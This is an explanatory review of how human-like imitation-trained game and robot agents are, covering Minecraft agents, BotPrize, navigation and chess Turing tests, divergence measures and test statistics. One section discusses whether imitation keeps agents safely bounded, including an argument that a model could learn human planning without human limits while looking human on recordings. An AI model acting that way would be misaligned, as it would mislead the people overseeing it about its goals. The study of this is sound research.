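# Measuring how human-like imitation-trained agents are in games and driving

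## What is an imitation-pretrained agent, and what could "human-like" mean for it?

An imitation-pretrained agent is a computer program that first learned to act by imitating recordings of people. Video games and driving suit such agents because recordings of both are plentiful and researchers can safely test the agent thousands of times in a simulator. Developers want these agents as opponents, teammates and stand-ins for other road users, and often describe them as human-like. The term can mean several different things, and an agent can be human-like in one sense but not in another.

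In Minecraft, players chop trees, craft tools and survive nights full of monsters in a world made of blocks. A demonstration is a recording of someone playing that pairs every screen image with the player's key presses and mouse movements. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes. In practice, it is a neural network that takes in recent screen images and outputs a probability for each available action, such as 0.8 for hitting the tree again and 0.1 for turning left. Researchers write this as π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), the probability of action a at moment t given the observations up to that moment.

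Behaviour cloning trains the policy network to predict what the human did, without specifying what the human was trying to achieve. For each recorded screen, the training program looks up the probability the network gave to the human's actual action and adjusts the network to raise it. Over all recorded moments, it minimises the sum of −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t).

There are two ways to test the result. An open-loop test uses recordings held back from training and measures how often the policy predicts the player's action. The next image always comes from the recording, regardless of the prediction, so each mistake counts only once. A closed-loop test connects the policy to the game, where its actions change what it observes next. A single run from a given start is called a rollout. In a rollout, mistakes can build on each other: the agent turns slightly too far from the tree, receives a view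 that few demonstrations contained, predicts worse from it and drifts further. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on styles of play, Lin (2025) calls this compounding error and describes it as the well-known weakness of behaviour cloning.

### How three game agents learned, and what their makers measured

Most videos of people playing Minecraft show the screen but not the keys pressed, so they can't serve as demonstrations until the actions are recovered. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI recovered them with an inverse dynamics model, a separate network that infers the key presses and mouse movements at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next because the later frames show the effects of the action. They trained the model on 1,962 hours of play by hired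 contractors, whose inputs they logged. On contractor play it had not trained on, the model inferred 90.6% of key presses correctly. The team then ran it on about 70,000 hours of web video and trained an agent to imitate the inferred actions.

The clone chopped trees, swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks beneath itself. But it played poorly, averaging 0.19 crafting tables in an hour (72,000 consecutive actions), compared with the contractors' 5.44. Open-loop scores were a bad guide to its play, because its predictions of the contractors' actions began to get worse after seven passes through the training data without a matching decline in its rollouts. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may play differently from people who post videos. If so, it is unclear which of these humans an agent is supposed to resemble.

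They also trained a version further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and penalizing it for straying from the policy it started with. That version made iron pickaxes in over 80% of its games and diamond pickaxes in 2.5%, while people with the same goal made iron pickaxes in 57% and diamond pickaxes in 12%. Both versions are imitation-pretrained agents, but a finding about how human-like the imitation-only version is would not carry over to the one trained further with rewards.

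Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained a policy on videos that show the player's actions. Some players overlay a picture of their gamepad on the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed. A network extracts the button presses and stick positions from this overlay, and the researchers mask the overlay before training so that the policy cannot read the actions from it. They used behavior cloning on 40,000 hours of such play from more than 1,000 games. The policy takes a single frame and outputs the next 16 actions.

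Training on the raw recordings produced a model that was idle too often, so Magne and colleagues kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. This filter is sensible if the aim is to win fights, but it matters for human-likeness because the filtered recordings contain less standing still than real play does.

ByteDance's Seed group built the agent in *Game-TARS* (2025) on a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. The group trained it on over 20,000 hours of keyboard-and-mouse play. In some of this play, the players spoke their thoughts aloud, so the agent learned to write short reasoning before some of its actions. Later training added material from coding and ordinary computer use, along with reasoning the model had generated. The developers kept this reasoning only where it led to the action the human had taken.

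*Game-TARS* compares two training objectives and shows how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. In recorded play, over 90% of actions repeat the previous one. A model trained with the standard objective predicted 59% of recorded actions correctly, while a model trained with an objective that gave less weight to repeats predicted 47%. In live Minecraft combat, however, the standard model succeeded 14.5% of the time and the reweighted model 22.2%. The standard model had largely learned to repeat the previous action. When repeats were excluded, it predicted 12% of recorded actions correctly, compared with 39% for the reweighted model.

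Both recent papers report task success, but neither reports a test of human-likeness. For NitroGen, people watched five rollouts on each of 30 tasks in ten games and judged only whether the agent had succeeded. *Game-TARS* reports success rates, numbers of steps and game scores. At least four novices played each of the unfamiliar web games, but the paper uses only their best scores for comparison, so "near-human" there means a similar score. The paper also describes the model's selective reasoning as approximating human-like decision-making, but supports this only with scores and counts of generated text. Both teams pause the game while the model computes in at least some tests, so those results can't show whether the agents' reaction times are human-like.

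### Three meanings of "human-like"

Lin doubts that anyone can write down what all human play has in common, and compares human play to a family whose members resemble each other in overlapping ways without sharing any one feature. Lin instead defines human-like play by ruling out behavior that is plainly not human, such as rapid camera shaking, aimless spinning or pacing back and forth without progress. Lin attributes the regularities in human play to bodies (reaction delays, limits on smooth movement), minds (biases, limited foresight) and social convention. Ruling out plainly non-human behavior is a good way to catch bad agents, but avoiding such behavior is only weak evidence that an agent is human-like. People who call an agent human-like usually mean one of three stronger things.

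Calling an agent "human-like" may mean that judges who watch it cannot tell it from a person. It may mean that the agent's statistics match people's, so that over many rollouts it does each thing about as often as they do. Or it may mean that the agent's actions have human-like causes, so that it builds a wall for the sort of reason a person would.

To see how the three differ, suppose that nine in ten Minecraft players build a shelter at dusk because they expect monsters, and the rest keep mining.

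- Agent A always builds a shelter, with natural-looking movements. A judge who watches one clip has nothing to go on, but over a hundred evenings the agent builds a hundred shelters where people would build about ninety.
- Agent B builds on nine evenings in ten while its camera jerks about many times a second. Its choices match the human figures exactly and any judge will spot it. (Statistics on camera movement would catch it too, if someone thought to collect them. A statistical match only ever covers the quantities somebody counted.)
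- Agent C builds on nine evenings in ten and moves naturally, but what triggers the building is orange light on the screen. It passes both tests at dusk. In a cave lit by lava it starts walling itself in at noon.

Some real agents resemble Agent C. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that the Video PreTraining agent mistook a villager for a tree trunk and punched it to death. The villager wore brown clothes and was standing still under green leaves.

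### Measuring how far two distributions differ

The second meaning requires measuring how far the agent's behaviour is from human behaviour. If P is the probability distribution over human actions and Q is the agent's, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It equals half the sum of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all actions, and ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they have no actions in common.

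Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of two probabilities, here the probability P(a) that a human takes action a and the probability Q(a) that the agent does. The divergence from human to agent is the sum of P(a) log[P(a)/Q(a)] over all actions, which weights each action by how often humans take it. The divergence from agent to human is the sum of Q(a) log[Q(a)/P(a)], which weights each action by how often the agent takes it.

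At dusk, P gives 0.9 to sheltering and 0.1 to mining. Compare agent A, which always shelters, with an agent that picks either action half the time. For the second agent, the human-to-agent figure is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. The rest follow in the same way:

| Agent | Total variation | KL, human to agent | KL, agent to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shelters | 0.1 | infinite | 0.105 |
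| Shelters half the time | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.511 |

The agent that always shelters is closer to people on two of the three measures. Its human-to-agent divergence is infinite, however, because people sometimes mine at dusk and this agent never does. A claim that an agent is "closer to human" therefore needs to specify the distance used.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that behaviour cloning minimises a distance between human and agent, namely the divergence from human to agent. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) writes the objective as that divergence averaged over the situations in the human recordings, so situations that only the agent gets into do not affect it.

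The direction of the divergence also matters. Ke and colleagues point out that the divergence from human to agent heavily penalises an agent for leaving out something humans do, but has no explicit penalty for adding something they do not. Suppose every human shelters at dusk, and the agent does too, except on one evening in a hundred, when it attacks a villager. The divergence from human to agent is then only about 0.01, while the divergence from agent to human is infinite.

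Ke and colleagues illustrate the problem with demonstrators who steer around a tree, half to the left and half to the right. If the policy can only represent one preferred direction with a fixed spread around it, the best fit under the cloning objective covers both routes and the space between them. The agent then often hits the tree, although no demonstrator drove that way. Policies that can represent separate options avoid this failure, and Lin credits methods based on diffusion models with keeping such options apart. These models produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point.

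### The hope that a copy of humans stays within human limits

Human-likeness matters partly because it makes agents more pleasant opponents, and partly because some people hope it makes them safer. Boundedness and predictability help describe what that safety would involve. An agent is bounded if its probability of seriously harmful behaviour is known and very low, even in unusual situations. It is predictable to the degree that an observer can forecast its actions, including in new situations. An agent can have one property without the other. One that burns down every house it comes across on a shared Minecraft server is highly predictable but not bounded, and one that builds strange sculptures may be bounded even though its actions are hard to forecast.

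The hope is that an agent trained to imitate humans will do roughly what humans do and no worse. If hardly any player burns down houses, a good copy should hardly ever do it. But even a perfect copy reproduces whatever the recorded players did, and Baker and colleagues list imitating inappropriate behaviour among the harms developers will need to watch for as the method spreads.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proved a version of the hope for an imitator that keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model of our player shelters with probability 0.9 and mines with probability 0.1, while another shelters with probability 0.7 and mines with probability 0.3. The imitator then shelters with probability 0.7 and mines with probability 0.1. With the remaining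 probability of 0.2, it hands the decision back to the human. It hands back fewer decisions as the models come to agree. In a toy simulation, it did so about 487 times in 32,768 steps.

If an event is sufficiently unlikely when the human is in control, there is a provable upper bound on its probability when this imitator is in control. The bound falls slowly, roughly with a power of the logarithm of how rare the event is for the human, so an act with a one-in-a-billion chance under the human can be far more likely under the imitator. The proof also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic, and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Plain behaviour cloning has no such guarantee. The basic Video PreTraining and NitroGen policies always act and cannot hand control back to a person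 in unfamiliar situations.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a post on a discussion forum, challenges the hope by arguing that a model may match human actions without learning the process that causes them. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible enough model trained to predict them may learn to plan, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the human process. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn the planning without the limit. Its actions could then look human on ordinary recordings even though it lacked the limit that kept the human's behaviour moderate. This concern hardly applies to NitroGen, which reacts to one frame and, as Magne and colleagues acknowledge, cannot plan over long horizons. It applies more plausibly to the *Game-TARS* agent, which writes out plans and keeps its earlier reasoning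 for more than 2,000 steps.

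## Can human judges tell the agent from a person?

In a Turing-style test, people try to tell an agent's behaviour from a human's. The test is named after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge question a person and a machine by text and try to identify the machine. In a game, the judge relies on what the players do. If judges cannot tell the two apart, the agent is human-like in the sense that observers mistake it for a person, even if its behaviour differs statistically from people's or it acts for different reasons.

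### Choices in setting up the test

Judges can either play against the agent or watch a recording. Playing lets them test a suspicion, for example by hiding to see whether the agent comes looking, but staying alive takes some of their attention. Judges who watch a recording can give it their full attention, but they see only what the researchers recorded and selected.

When judges rate players one at a time, the result depends on how suspicious the judges are. A judge who suspects everybody will catch every agent but also accuse every human. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing judges a human and an agent side by side and asking which is the human. This method also gives a known score for a perfect copy, which judges should mistake for the human half the time.

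Separate ratings have no such fixed target. A perfect copy should be judged human as often as real people are, which might be 80% of the time in one test and only 40% in another. A score of 45% could therefore be just below the human rate in some tests and above it in others.

Results also depend on who the judges are and what they are asked. Regular players know how people play their game, and probably know its usual bots as well. Judges may be asked to identify the human, or only to choose which player looks more human-like. In the second task, an agent can be chosen over a clumsy rival even if no judge would mistake it for a person.

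### BotPrize, where the judges play

The best-known test in which the judges also play is BotPrize, a contest set in Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooting game in which players score points by killing each other in 3D arenas. Its organiser, Hingston, described the first contest, held in 2008, in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009). In each ten-minute match, one judge fought one human player and one bot. Each of the five judges faced each of the five human players and five bots once.

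Four of the five judges were keen and proficient players, including a game designer and an expert-level player. The fifth was a prominent AI researcher. The human players were male computer science students aged 18 to 25 who described themselves as moderately skilled. They played for a small cash prize, and Hingston told them to play as they normally would. Judges and entrants knew all this beforehand, so "human" in this contest meant a moderately skilled young man who was trying to win.

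Hingston also removed clues that had nothing to do with play. Every character had the same body and a random name, and nobody could chat. The remaining difference was that people saw and heard the game, while bots received data such as item positions and messages that another player had come into view.

After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a five-point scale from "not very humanlike bot" to "this player is human", and could call both human or neither. To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges, and none succeeded. Hingston set the mark that high because a real person could in principle get the top rating from every judge, whereas if judges had to choose between two people, each person could expect only half the votes.

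The rules changed in 2010, as Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen explain in *UTˆ2*, a paper on the bot they entered. All the bots and human judges now played in one match, and everyone carried a "judging gun" to tag opponents as human or bot. Each player could judge each opponent once. A correct tag killed the opponent and earned the shooter 10 points. If the tag was wrong, the shooter died and lost 10 points. A player's humanness rating was the share of tags on that player that were "human".

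In 2010, the seven human players received humanness scores between 35.5% and 80%, and five of them scored below 50%. All five bots scored lower than every human, and the best bot scored 31.8%.

In 2012, judges voted two bots "human" more than half the time. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, report 52.2% for Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot and 51.9% for their own bot, UT^2. The next best bot scored 36%. MirrorBot was judged 23 times and UT^2 27 times, so their percentages correspond to 12 and 14 "human" votes. One vote fewer would have put either bot below 50%.

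The human players averaged only 40% that year, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, so judges in this game could not reliably pick out the people. A bot that played exactly like those people should also have scored about 40%, though the article presents the result as the bots being more human-like than half of the humans they competed against. If the bots' higher scores were not due to chance, the two bots showed more of what the judges took for humanness than the humans did, which is different from playing like them.

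The judging gun also changed how people played. Players have little reason to stand near opponents and watch them in an ordinary match, but in the judging game they often did so while deciding whether an opponent was human. Schrum and colleagues overlooked this in 2010 and later added a routine that made UT^2 stand back and watch opponents it had not yet judged. The routine imitated how people behave when taking part in a Turing test, and it would look odd in a normal match.

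### Which human recordings UT^2 reused

The UT^2 bot used human recordings only for moving around. In the version Schrum and colleagues describe, players had run through each level alone, with no enemies, collecting items and exploring as much as they could. The database stored the player's position at each moment, not the keys they pressed. When the bot got stuck, or had no more pressing task than exploring, it looked up the nearest recorded path and followed the points along it. This made the bot get stuck less often, but it worked only on levels that someone had recorded.

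By 2012, Schrum and colleagues were also collecting paths from standard matches, but they filtered out anything recorded when opponents were present, because people dodge and weave in a fight and the same movements look strange in an empty corridor.

The bot's fighting behavior came from an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly altered a population of small neural networks and kept the ones that did well at dealing damage, avoiding damage and not bumping into things when playing against the game's built-in bots. During evolution, Schrum and colleagues restricted what the bot could do, based on what they knew about how players tell people from bots. For example, the bot could not back into a wall, and its aim got worse when it or its target was moving or when the target was far away.

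UT^2 was therefore not an imitation-pretrained agent, since nobody trained it to predict what a person would do next. Its designers imposed its human-like aim. Its win is mainly evidence that experts who know what judges look for can hand-code enough of it into a bot to win.

### Shooter bots trained on human play

Hingston also summarises some earlier tests, two of which come closer to imitation learning. In one, Soni and Hingston trained a neural network on recorded human play and had people play against the trained bots and standard scripted ones. People found the trained bots more humanlike and more fun. This supports behaviour cloning, but because the trained bots were compared only with scripted bots, it doesn't show whether anyone would have mistaken them for people.

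In the other, Gorman and colleagues used imitation learning to train bots to navigate and move. They showed people clips, asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each player was to be human, and averaged the ratings, weighted by the viewers' gaming experience. By this measure, the bots were as believable as the human players. But navigation and movement are only part of playing a shooter, as the design of UT^2 shows.

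A third study found that bots can pass as human fairly often without using human recordings, so passing at that rate is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from people. Laird and Duchi modified bots for the shooter Quake to see which traits, such as decision time and aiming skill, made them look human. Eight judges watched videos filmed from the player's viewpoint. They correctly identified humans in 16 of 18 judgments but bots in only 27 of 48, so they mistook a bot for a person 44% of the time.

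### The navigation test, where judges watch pairs

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) studied a much narrower skill. The only task, in a modern 3D video game, was to reach a marked container somewhere on a large map. Players could not jump or attack, so judges had little to judge by except the route and the way the character moved.

The two agents learned to reach a goal by trial and error, without demonstrations. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and lost reward for dying and for every step they took. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its own position and the direction and distance of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse 32-by-32 image showing how far away things were. Devlin and colleagues expected the hybrid agent to look more human because its input was closer to what a person sees.

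Two studies each used 30 judges, all recruited through their employer's internal mailing lists. Each judge watched ten pairs of videos and answered the question "Which video is more likely to be human?" Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and four showed the two agents. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos because people had to stand still to end the recording, which would have given the answer away.

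Judges picked the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. If an agent were indistinguishable from a person, they would pick the human 50% of the time. In every human–agent pair, the majority of judges picked the human.

These two figures show that the hybrid was easier to tell from a person, yet judges who compared the two agents directly tended to find it more human-like, choosing it 78% of the time in the first study and 62% in the second. Different people judged each agent against humans, and they saw different clips, so the discrepancy could come from the groups or the clips. Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgments may also depend on what else a judge has just seen. Whatever the cause, asking which agent is more human-like and asking which is harder to tell from a human can produce opposite rankings.

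All 30 judges in the study saw the same ten pairs of clips, and the human clips came from only three players, so the study is smaller than the number of judges makes it look. It gives a good idea of how people react to those clips, but a rougher one of how often people would identify these agents in general.

### Judging a plain clone against other agents

In two newer studies, judges assessed a behaviour-cloned agent alongside agents trained in other ways. Both studies use a simulated robot hand instead of a game character. The hand opens a door, hammers in a nail, turns a pen to a target angle, or picks up a ball and moves it. Each task has 25 recordings of a person controlling the hand remotely.

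Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, wanted agents that pursue a reward but move the way people do. Their method, macro action quantization (MAQ), has two stages:

1. They cut the human recordings into short stretches of eight or nine consecutive actions. One network compresses each stretch into a list of numbers, which the program replaces with the nearest entry in a small "codebook" of 8 or 16 entries. A second network learns to rebuild the original stretch from that entry and the current position of the hand and objects. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt actions, and also pulls the codebook entries and the compressed stretches towards each other.
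2. They then train a policy by trial and error to earn reward, but it can only choose codebook entries. The second network turns each choice into a stretch of actions, which the hand carries out in full before the policy chooses again.

One part of the agent learned to produce hand movements by imitating human recordings, which limits how the hand can move. Another part learned by reward which of those movements to make next.

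*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiMAQ, which adds a second, finer codebook. The policy picks a fine entry, and the program maps it to the nearest coarse entry before rebuilding the movement. The second codebook is meant to make the coarse entries cover the recorded movements more closely.

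Both teams combined their method with three existing reward-learning algorithms, SAC, IQL and RLPD. By itself, SAC learns only from its own trial and error, while IQL and RLPD also draw on the human recordings. In each trial of the judged test, a judge saw one human clip and one agent clip and had to say which was the human. Guo and colleagues had 19 judges, and Luqman and colleagues had 22, who did 24 trials each.

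| Agent | Average task success | Taken for human, Guo and colleagues | Taken for human, Luqman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 11% | 24% | 24% |
| SAC | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| IQL | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| RLPD | 68% | 24% | 25% |
| MAQ + SAC | 28% | 34% | 33% |
| MAQ + IQL | 39% | 32% | 32% |
| MAQ + RLPD | 52% | 39% | 37% |
| HiMAQ + SAC | 32% | not tested | 34% |
| HiMAQ + IQL | 68% | not tested | 38% |
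| HiMAQ + RLPD | 61% | not tested | 43% |

The two panels agree closely on the seven agents both judged. Agents restricted to human-derived movements did better than the rest, and judges mistook the plain clone for a human in about a quarter of trials.

The case for HiMAQ over MAQ is weaker. Luqman and colleagues ran 528 trials on ten agents, or about 53 per agent if the trials were spread evenly. The gap between 43% and 37% would then be about three trials. They did no formal significance testing, and say that such testing and a larger, more varied panel would strengthen the findings.

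The clips were also better than the agents' average behaviour. Luqman and colleagues recorded 25 runs of each agent on each task, ranked them by a score that combined success and human-likeness, and drew the clips from the top five. They did this for every agent, so the comparison between agents is reasonably fair. But the best agent's 43% pass rate is based only on the top fifth of its runs. Judges who saw every run would probably identify it as an agent more often, and the test is unlikely to reveal strange behaviour that occurs in only one run in 25.

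Both teams also ran a ranking test, in which judges saw two clips, often both from agents, and chose the more human-like one. In Guo and colleagues' test, the human clips won 74% of their comparisons and MAQ + RLPD won 71%. Guo and colleagues call these results comparable, but this overstates how close the agent was, because its 71% includes wins over weak agents such as SAC. When the same judges had to pick out the human directly, they were right 61% of the time against MAQ + RLPD. Luqman and colleagues left the weak agents out of their ranking, and MAQ + RLPD won 48% of its comparisons while the human clips won 71%.

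### Why did the plain imitator do badly?

The behaviour-cloning agent, though trained purely to copy people, looked less human than one trained to maximise a reward, perhaps because it usually failed. It succeeded on the pen task 40% of the time, but on the door task only 2%, on the ball task 1%, and on the hammer task never. At a 2% success rate, 25 runs contain half a success on average, so nearly all of its five best door clips must have shown a hand failing to open a door. The human recordings all ended in success. Some judges complained about agents that could not even lift the hammer, although Guo and colleagues do not tie any of these comments to the behaviour-cloning agent in particular.

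Failing the task can't be the only thing that gives agents away, because RLPD succeeded 68% of the time but fooled judges no more often than the clone did. It opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and drove the nail in with one enormous blow. MAQ + SAC succeeded only 28% of the time but passed for human in a third of trials. Judges seem to catch both agents that fail and agents that succeed in a way no person would.

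The clone also imitated people poorly. Guo and colleagues scored how closely each agent's runs followed held-back human recordings, on a scale where 0 is as far away as a random agent and 1 is as close as the human recordings are to each other. For the sequence of hand and object positions, the clone averaged 0.16, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 for the MAQ agents. On the hammer task it scored −0.16, which is further from human than random movement. Its sequence of actions was more human-like, at 0.49. IQL shows almost the same gap between its position and action scores, so the drift expected of behaviour cloning may not explain the clone's gap.

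It is harder to say why the clone was such a poor copy. It had only 22 recordings per task to learn from, but the MAQ agents had the same 22. Unlike the clone, the MAQ agents also practised in the simulator, where they met the consequences of their own mistakes, and they committed to eight or nine actions at a time, which left fewer decisions to get wrong. When Guo and colleagues cut the stretches to a single action, MAQ + RLPD still scored 0.46 for positions, compared with 0.56 for stretches of nine, so the longer stretches don't explain most of its advantage over the clone. I would guess that practice matters most, but the single-action MAQ agents also used a codebook, and no judges saw them.

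In the hammer task, people took about 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, but the simulator stopped the agents after 200. Even a perfect copy of the people would usually have run out of time, so the clone's 0% success is weak evidence of how well it imitated them. When Guo and colleagues trained MAQ + RLPD with 450 steps instead, its success rose from 56% to 72%.

The pen results fit the idea that judges marked the clone down because it was a poor copy. The pen task was the only one where the clone followed the human recordings about as closely as the MAQ agents did, and it was also where the clone fooled judges most often. But every other agent also fooled judges most often on this task, and Luqman and colleagues report that judges often found no reliable cues. At most, these studies show that a clone trained on a couple of dozen recordings is easy to spot. They don't show how often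 a clone trained on tens of thousands of hours of play, like the Minecraft agent of Baker and colleagues, would fool the same judges.

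## What do judges go by, and what does passing show?

In the robot-hand tests, the agents that most often fooled judges used movements built from human recordings. But an agent can also pass a Turing-style test without recordings. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that did, in the same game and task that Devlin and colleagues had used, where a character runs to a marked container and judges compare its run with a person's.

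### Passing by removing what looked wrong

Milani and colleagues first watched the two agents that had failed the earlier test and noticed three bad habits. The agents swung the camera or turned suddenly, they often ran into walls, and they sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The team then took the hybrid agent, which learns by trial and error, and added a penalty for each habit:

- a penalty whenever the camera angle changed faster than a set threshold
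- a penalty of 0.05 for running into a wall
- a penalty of 0.01 for any step in which the character covered too little ground

Reaching the goal earned 1 point, so twenty collisions would cancel it out. The new agent also had finer steering, with six turning angles on each side instead of three. The researchers did not train it on recordings of people playing, so anything it learned about moving like a person came from their list of what had looked wrong.

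All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 60 steps, or 12 seconds, so differences in skill can't explain why judges treated them differently.

Milani and colleagues recruited judges on a crowdsourcing site and showed each of them six pairs of clips, with a person in one clip and an agent in the other. Devlin and colleagues had compared their judges' accuracy with guessing but had set no rule for passing, so Milani and colleagues introduced one. They calculated how often each judge picked the person, then took the median across judges. An agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for that median includes 50%.

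| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 67% to 100% | no |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 83% to 100% | no |
| With added penalties | 92 | 50% | 50% to 50% | yes |

The clips were fairly typical of each agent. Milani and colleagues drew them at random from 100 runs, leaving out those that were too long or shorter than ten seconds. Luqman and colleagues had instead shown judges each robot hand's best runs.

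### What the judges said they looked at

Judges also explained each choice in their own words. Two researchers sorted 395 of these explanations by the cues the judges mentioned. The most common cues were how smoothly the character moved, whether it responded to its surroundings (by staying on a path or collecting power-ups, for example), and whether it seemed to know where it was going. Smoothness made up about 40% of the cues for the clip a judge found more human-like and 49% of those for the other clip. Some judges mentioned collisions, their own way of playing, or a feeling.

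The penalties on camera swings and collisions therefore targeted behavior that judges look at. UT^2's designers had done much the same by hand when they restricted how their bot could aim and move.

Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, had already analysed hundreds of assessments of an agent that passed. The later study took its first list of cues from that work, and many of the same people ran it, so the two are not independent evidence about which cues matter. The later study adds a comparison with an agent that failed. Judges gave much the same mix of reasons for both agents, although they could spot only one of them, so a judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether the judge can tell an agent from a human.

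The judges' confidence was not a good guide to their accuracy either. On a scale from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain), the median was 2.17 both for the agent that passed and for the symbolic agent, which judges usually told apart from a human. Experience with games made no detectable difference to accuracy, although Milani and colleagues expect it would in a full game, where there is more to know than how people walk and run.

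Judges also interpreted the same cue in opposite ways. Those who picked the person in more than 80% of pairs more often described smooth movement as human, while less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, perhaps because they expected an AI to move more perfectly than a person. A score of 50% could therefore come from judges who see no difference between the clips, or from judges who see the difference clearly but disagree about which clip shows the person. Against the agent that passed, the middle half of the judges scored between 33% and 67%, which is what guessing would produce. A clean split into two camps is therefore unlikely, but the average could still conceal a milder disagreement.

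The wording of the question adds another difficulty. Judges had to say which clip "navigates more like a human would in the real world", because Milani and colleagues wanted a character that moves convincingly, rather than one that deceives players about who controls it. But people do things in games that they would not do in real life. One judge rejected a clip because a real person would have been badly hurt jumping down that far. If a human player had made that jump, the judge's answer would count as a mistake, even though the agent had not fooled anybody. Of the 53 explanations the researchers checked, 11 were clearly about how people play games, two were clearly about real-world movement, and 40 could have been either.

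### Chess, where the agent has to make mistakes

The navigation agent had to lose some clumsy habits. Chess programs have the opposite problem, because they are far better than any person and have to play worse in a believable way. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, tested this with 24 chess players, who each played eight blitz games, with five minutes on the clock for each side. Each player met four kinds of opponent twice:

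- a human, the same person throughout the experiment
- Maia, a neural network trained on human games to predict the moves people make
- Stockfish, the strongest engine available at the time, set to a low level
- Stockfish at full strength.

Games started from balanced positions at move ten. The opponent took ten seconds over every move, since a fast or uneven pace might have revealed what it was. After each game, players said whether they had faced a human or an engine.

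| Opponent | Playing strength | Judged human, of 48 games |
|---|---|---|
| Human | rated 1136 | 34 (71%) |
| Maia | about 1100 | 33 (69%) |
| Stockfish, low level | slightly above the players' average of 1564 | 18 (38%) |
| Stockfish, full strength | above any human | 12 (25%) |

The real person passed as human in only 71% of games, so 71% is the baseline for Maia, just as the 40% average for real people was the baseline for BotPrize's bots. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, also found that judges in text chat often mistook real people for machines. Jones and Bergen attribute this to people's changing assumptions about how good AI has become.

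Eisma and colleagues conclude that a Turing-style test in chess mainly tests whether a program can find the kind of suboptimal moves people make. Low-level Stockfish plays worse by occasionally choosing a lower-ranked move, so it mixes superhuman play with errors that make little sense to a person. Players thinking aloud used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often against it than against any other opponent. Maia learned its mistakes from people, and players usually accepted those mistakes as human.

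This is a plausible reading, but the four opponents also differed in strength. Players mostly beat the human and Maia, and mostly lost to full-strength Stockfish. Someone who ignored the moves and simply called every stronger opponent an engine would have produced a similar table. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend matching the opponents' ratings in future. The same shortcut could explain why stronger players were somewhat more likely to think Maia was human. Eisma and colleagues suggest that these players were better at recognising human moves and did not realise that an engine could make them, but the stronger players also found Maia weaker. (The correlation between a player's rating and calling Maia human was 0.38, which is not statistically significant with 24 players.)

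Players sometimes took mistakes as a sign of a human and sometimes as a sign of an engine. When they judged an opponent human, they often cited blunders that an engine would avoid. In the 14 games where they mistook the human opponent for an engine, their reasons also included simple mistakes, which they attributed to a weak engine. Eisma and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues of people watching a self-driving car go past. Some observers thought hard braking showed that a human was driving, while others thought it showed a computer whose sensors had detected something too late.

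### Why failing to find a difference is not enough

Players called Maia human 33 times and the real person 34 times. These similar counts don't rule out a real difference, because a small study can easily miss one. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, a non-significant result shows only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference, though the same data might be just as unsurprising if there were one.

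Suppose that judges shown a person and an agent side by side can pick out the person 60% of the time. How many judgments would a researcher need to notice? A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a result significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the researcher needs the true value to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. The number of judgments is then

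n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

With only 30 judgments, the test would detect that these judges do better than chance in about 18% of studies. The agent would "pass" in the other 82%, even though the judges are just as able to tell it from a human. A rule that passes an agent whenever the interval includes 50% therefore makes it easier to pass with less data.

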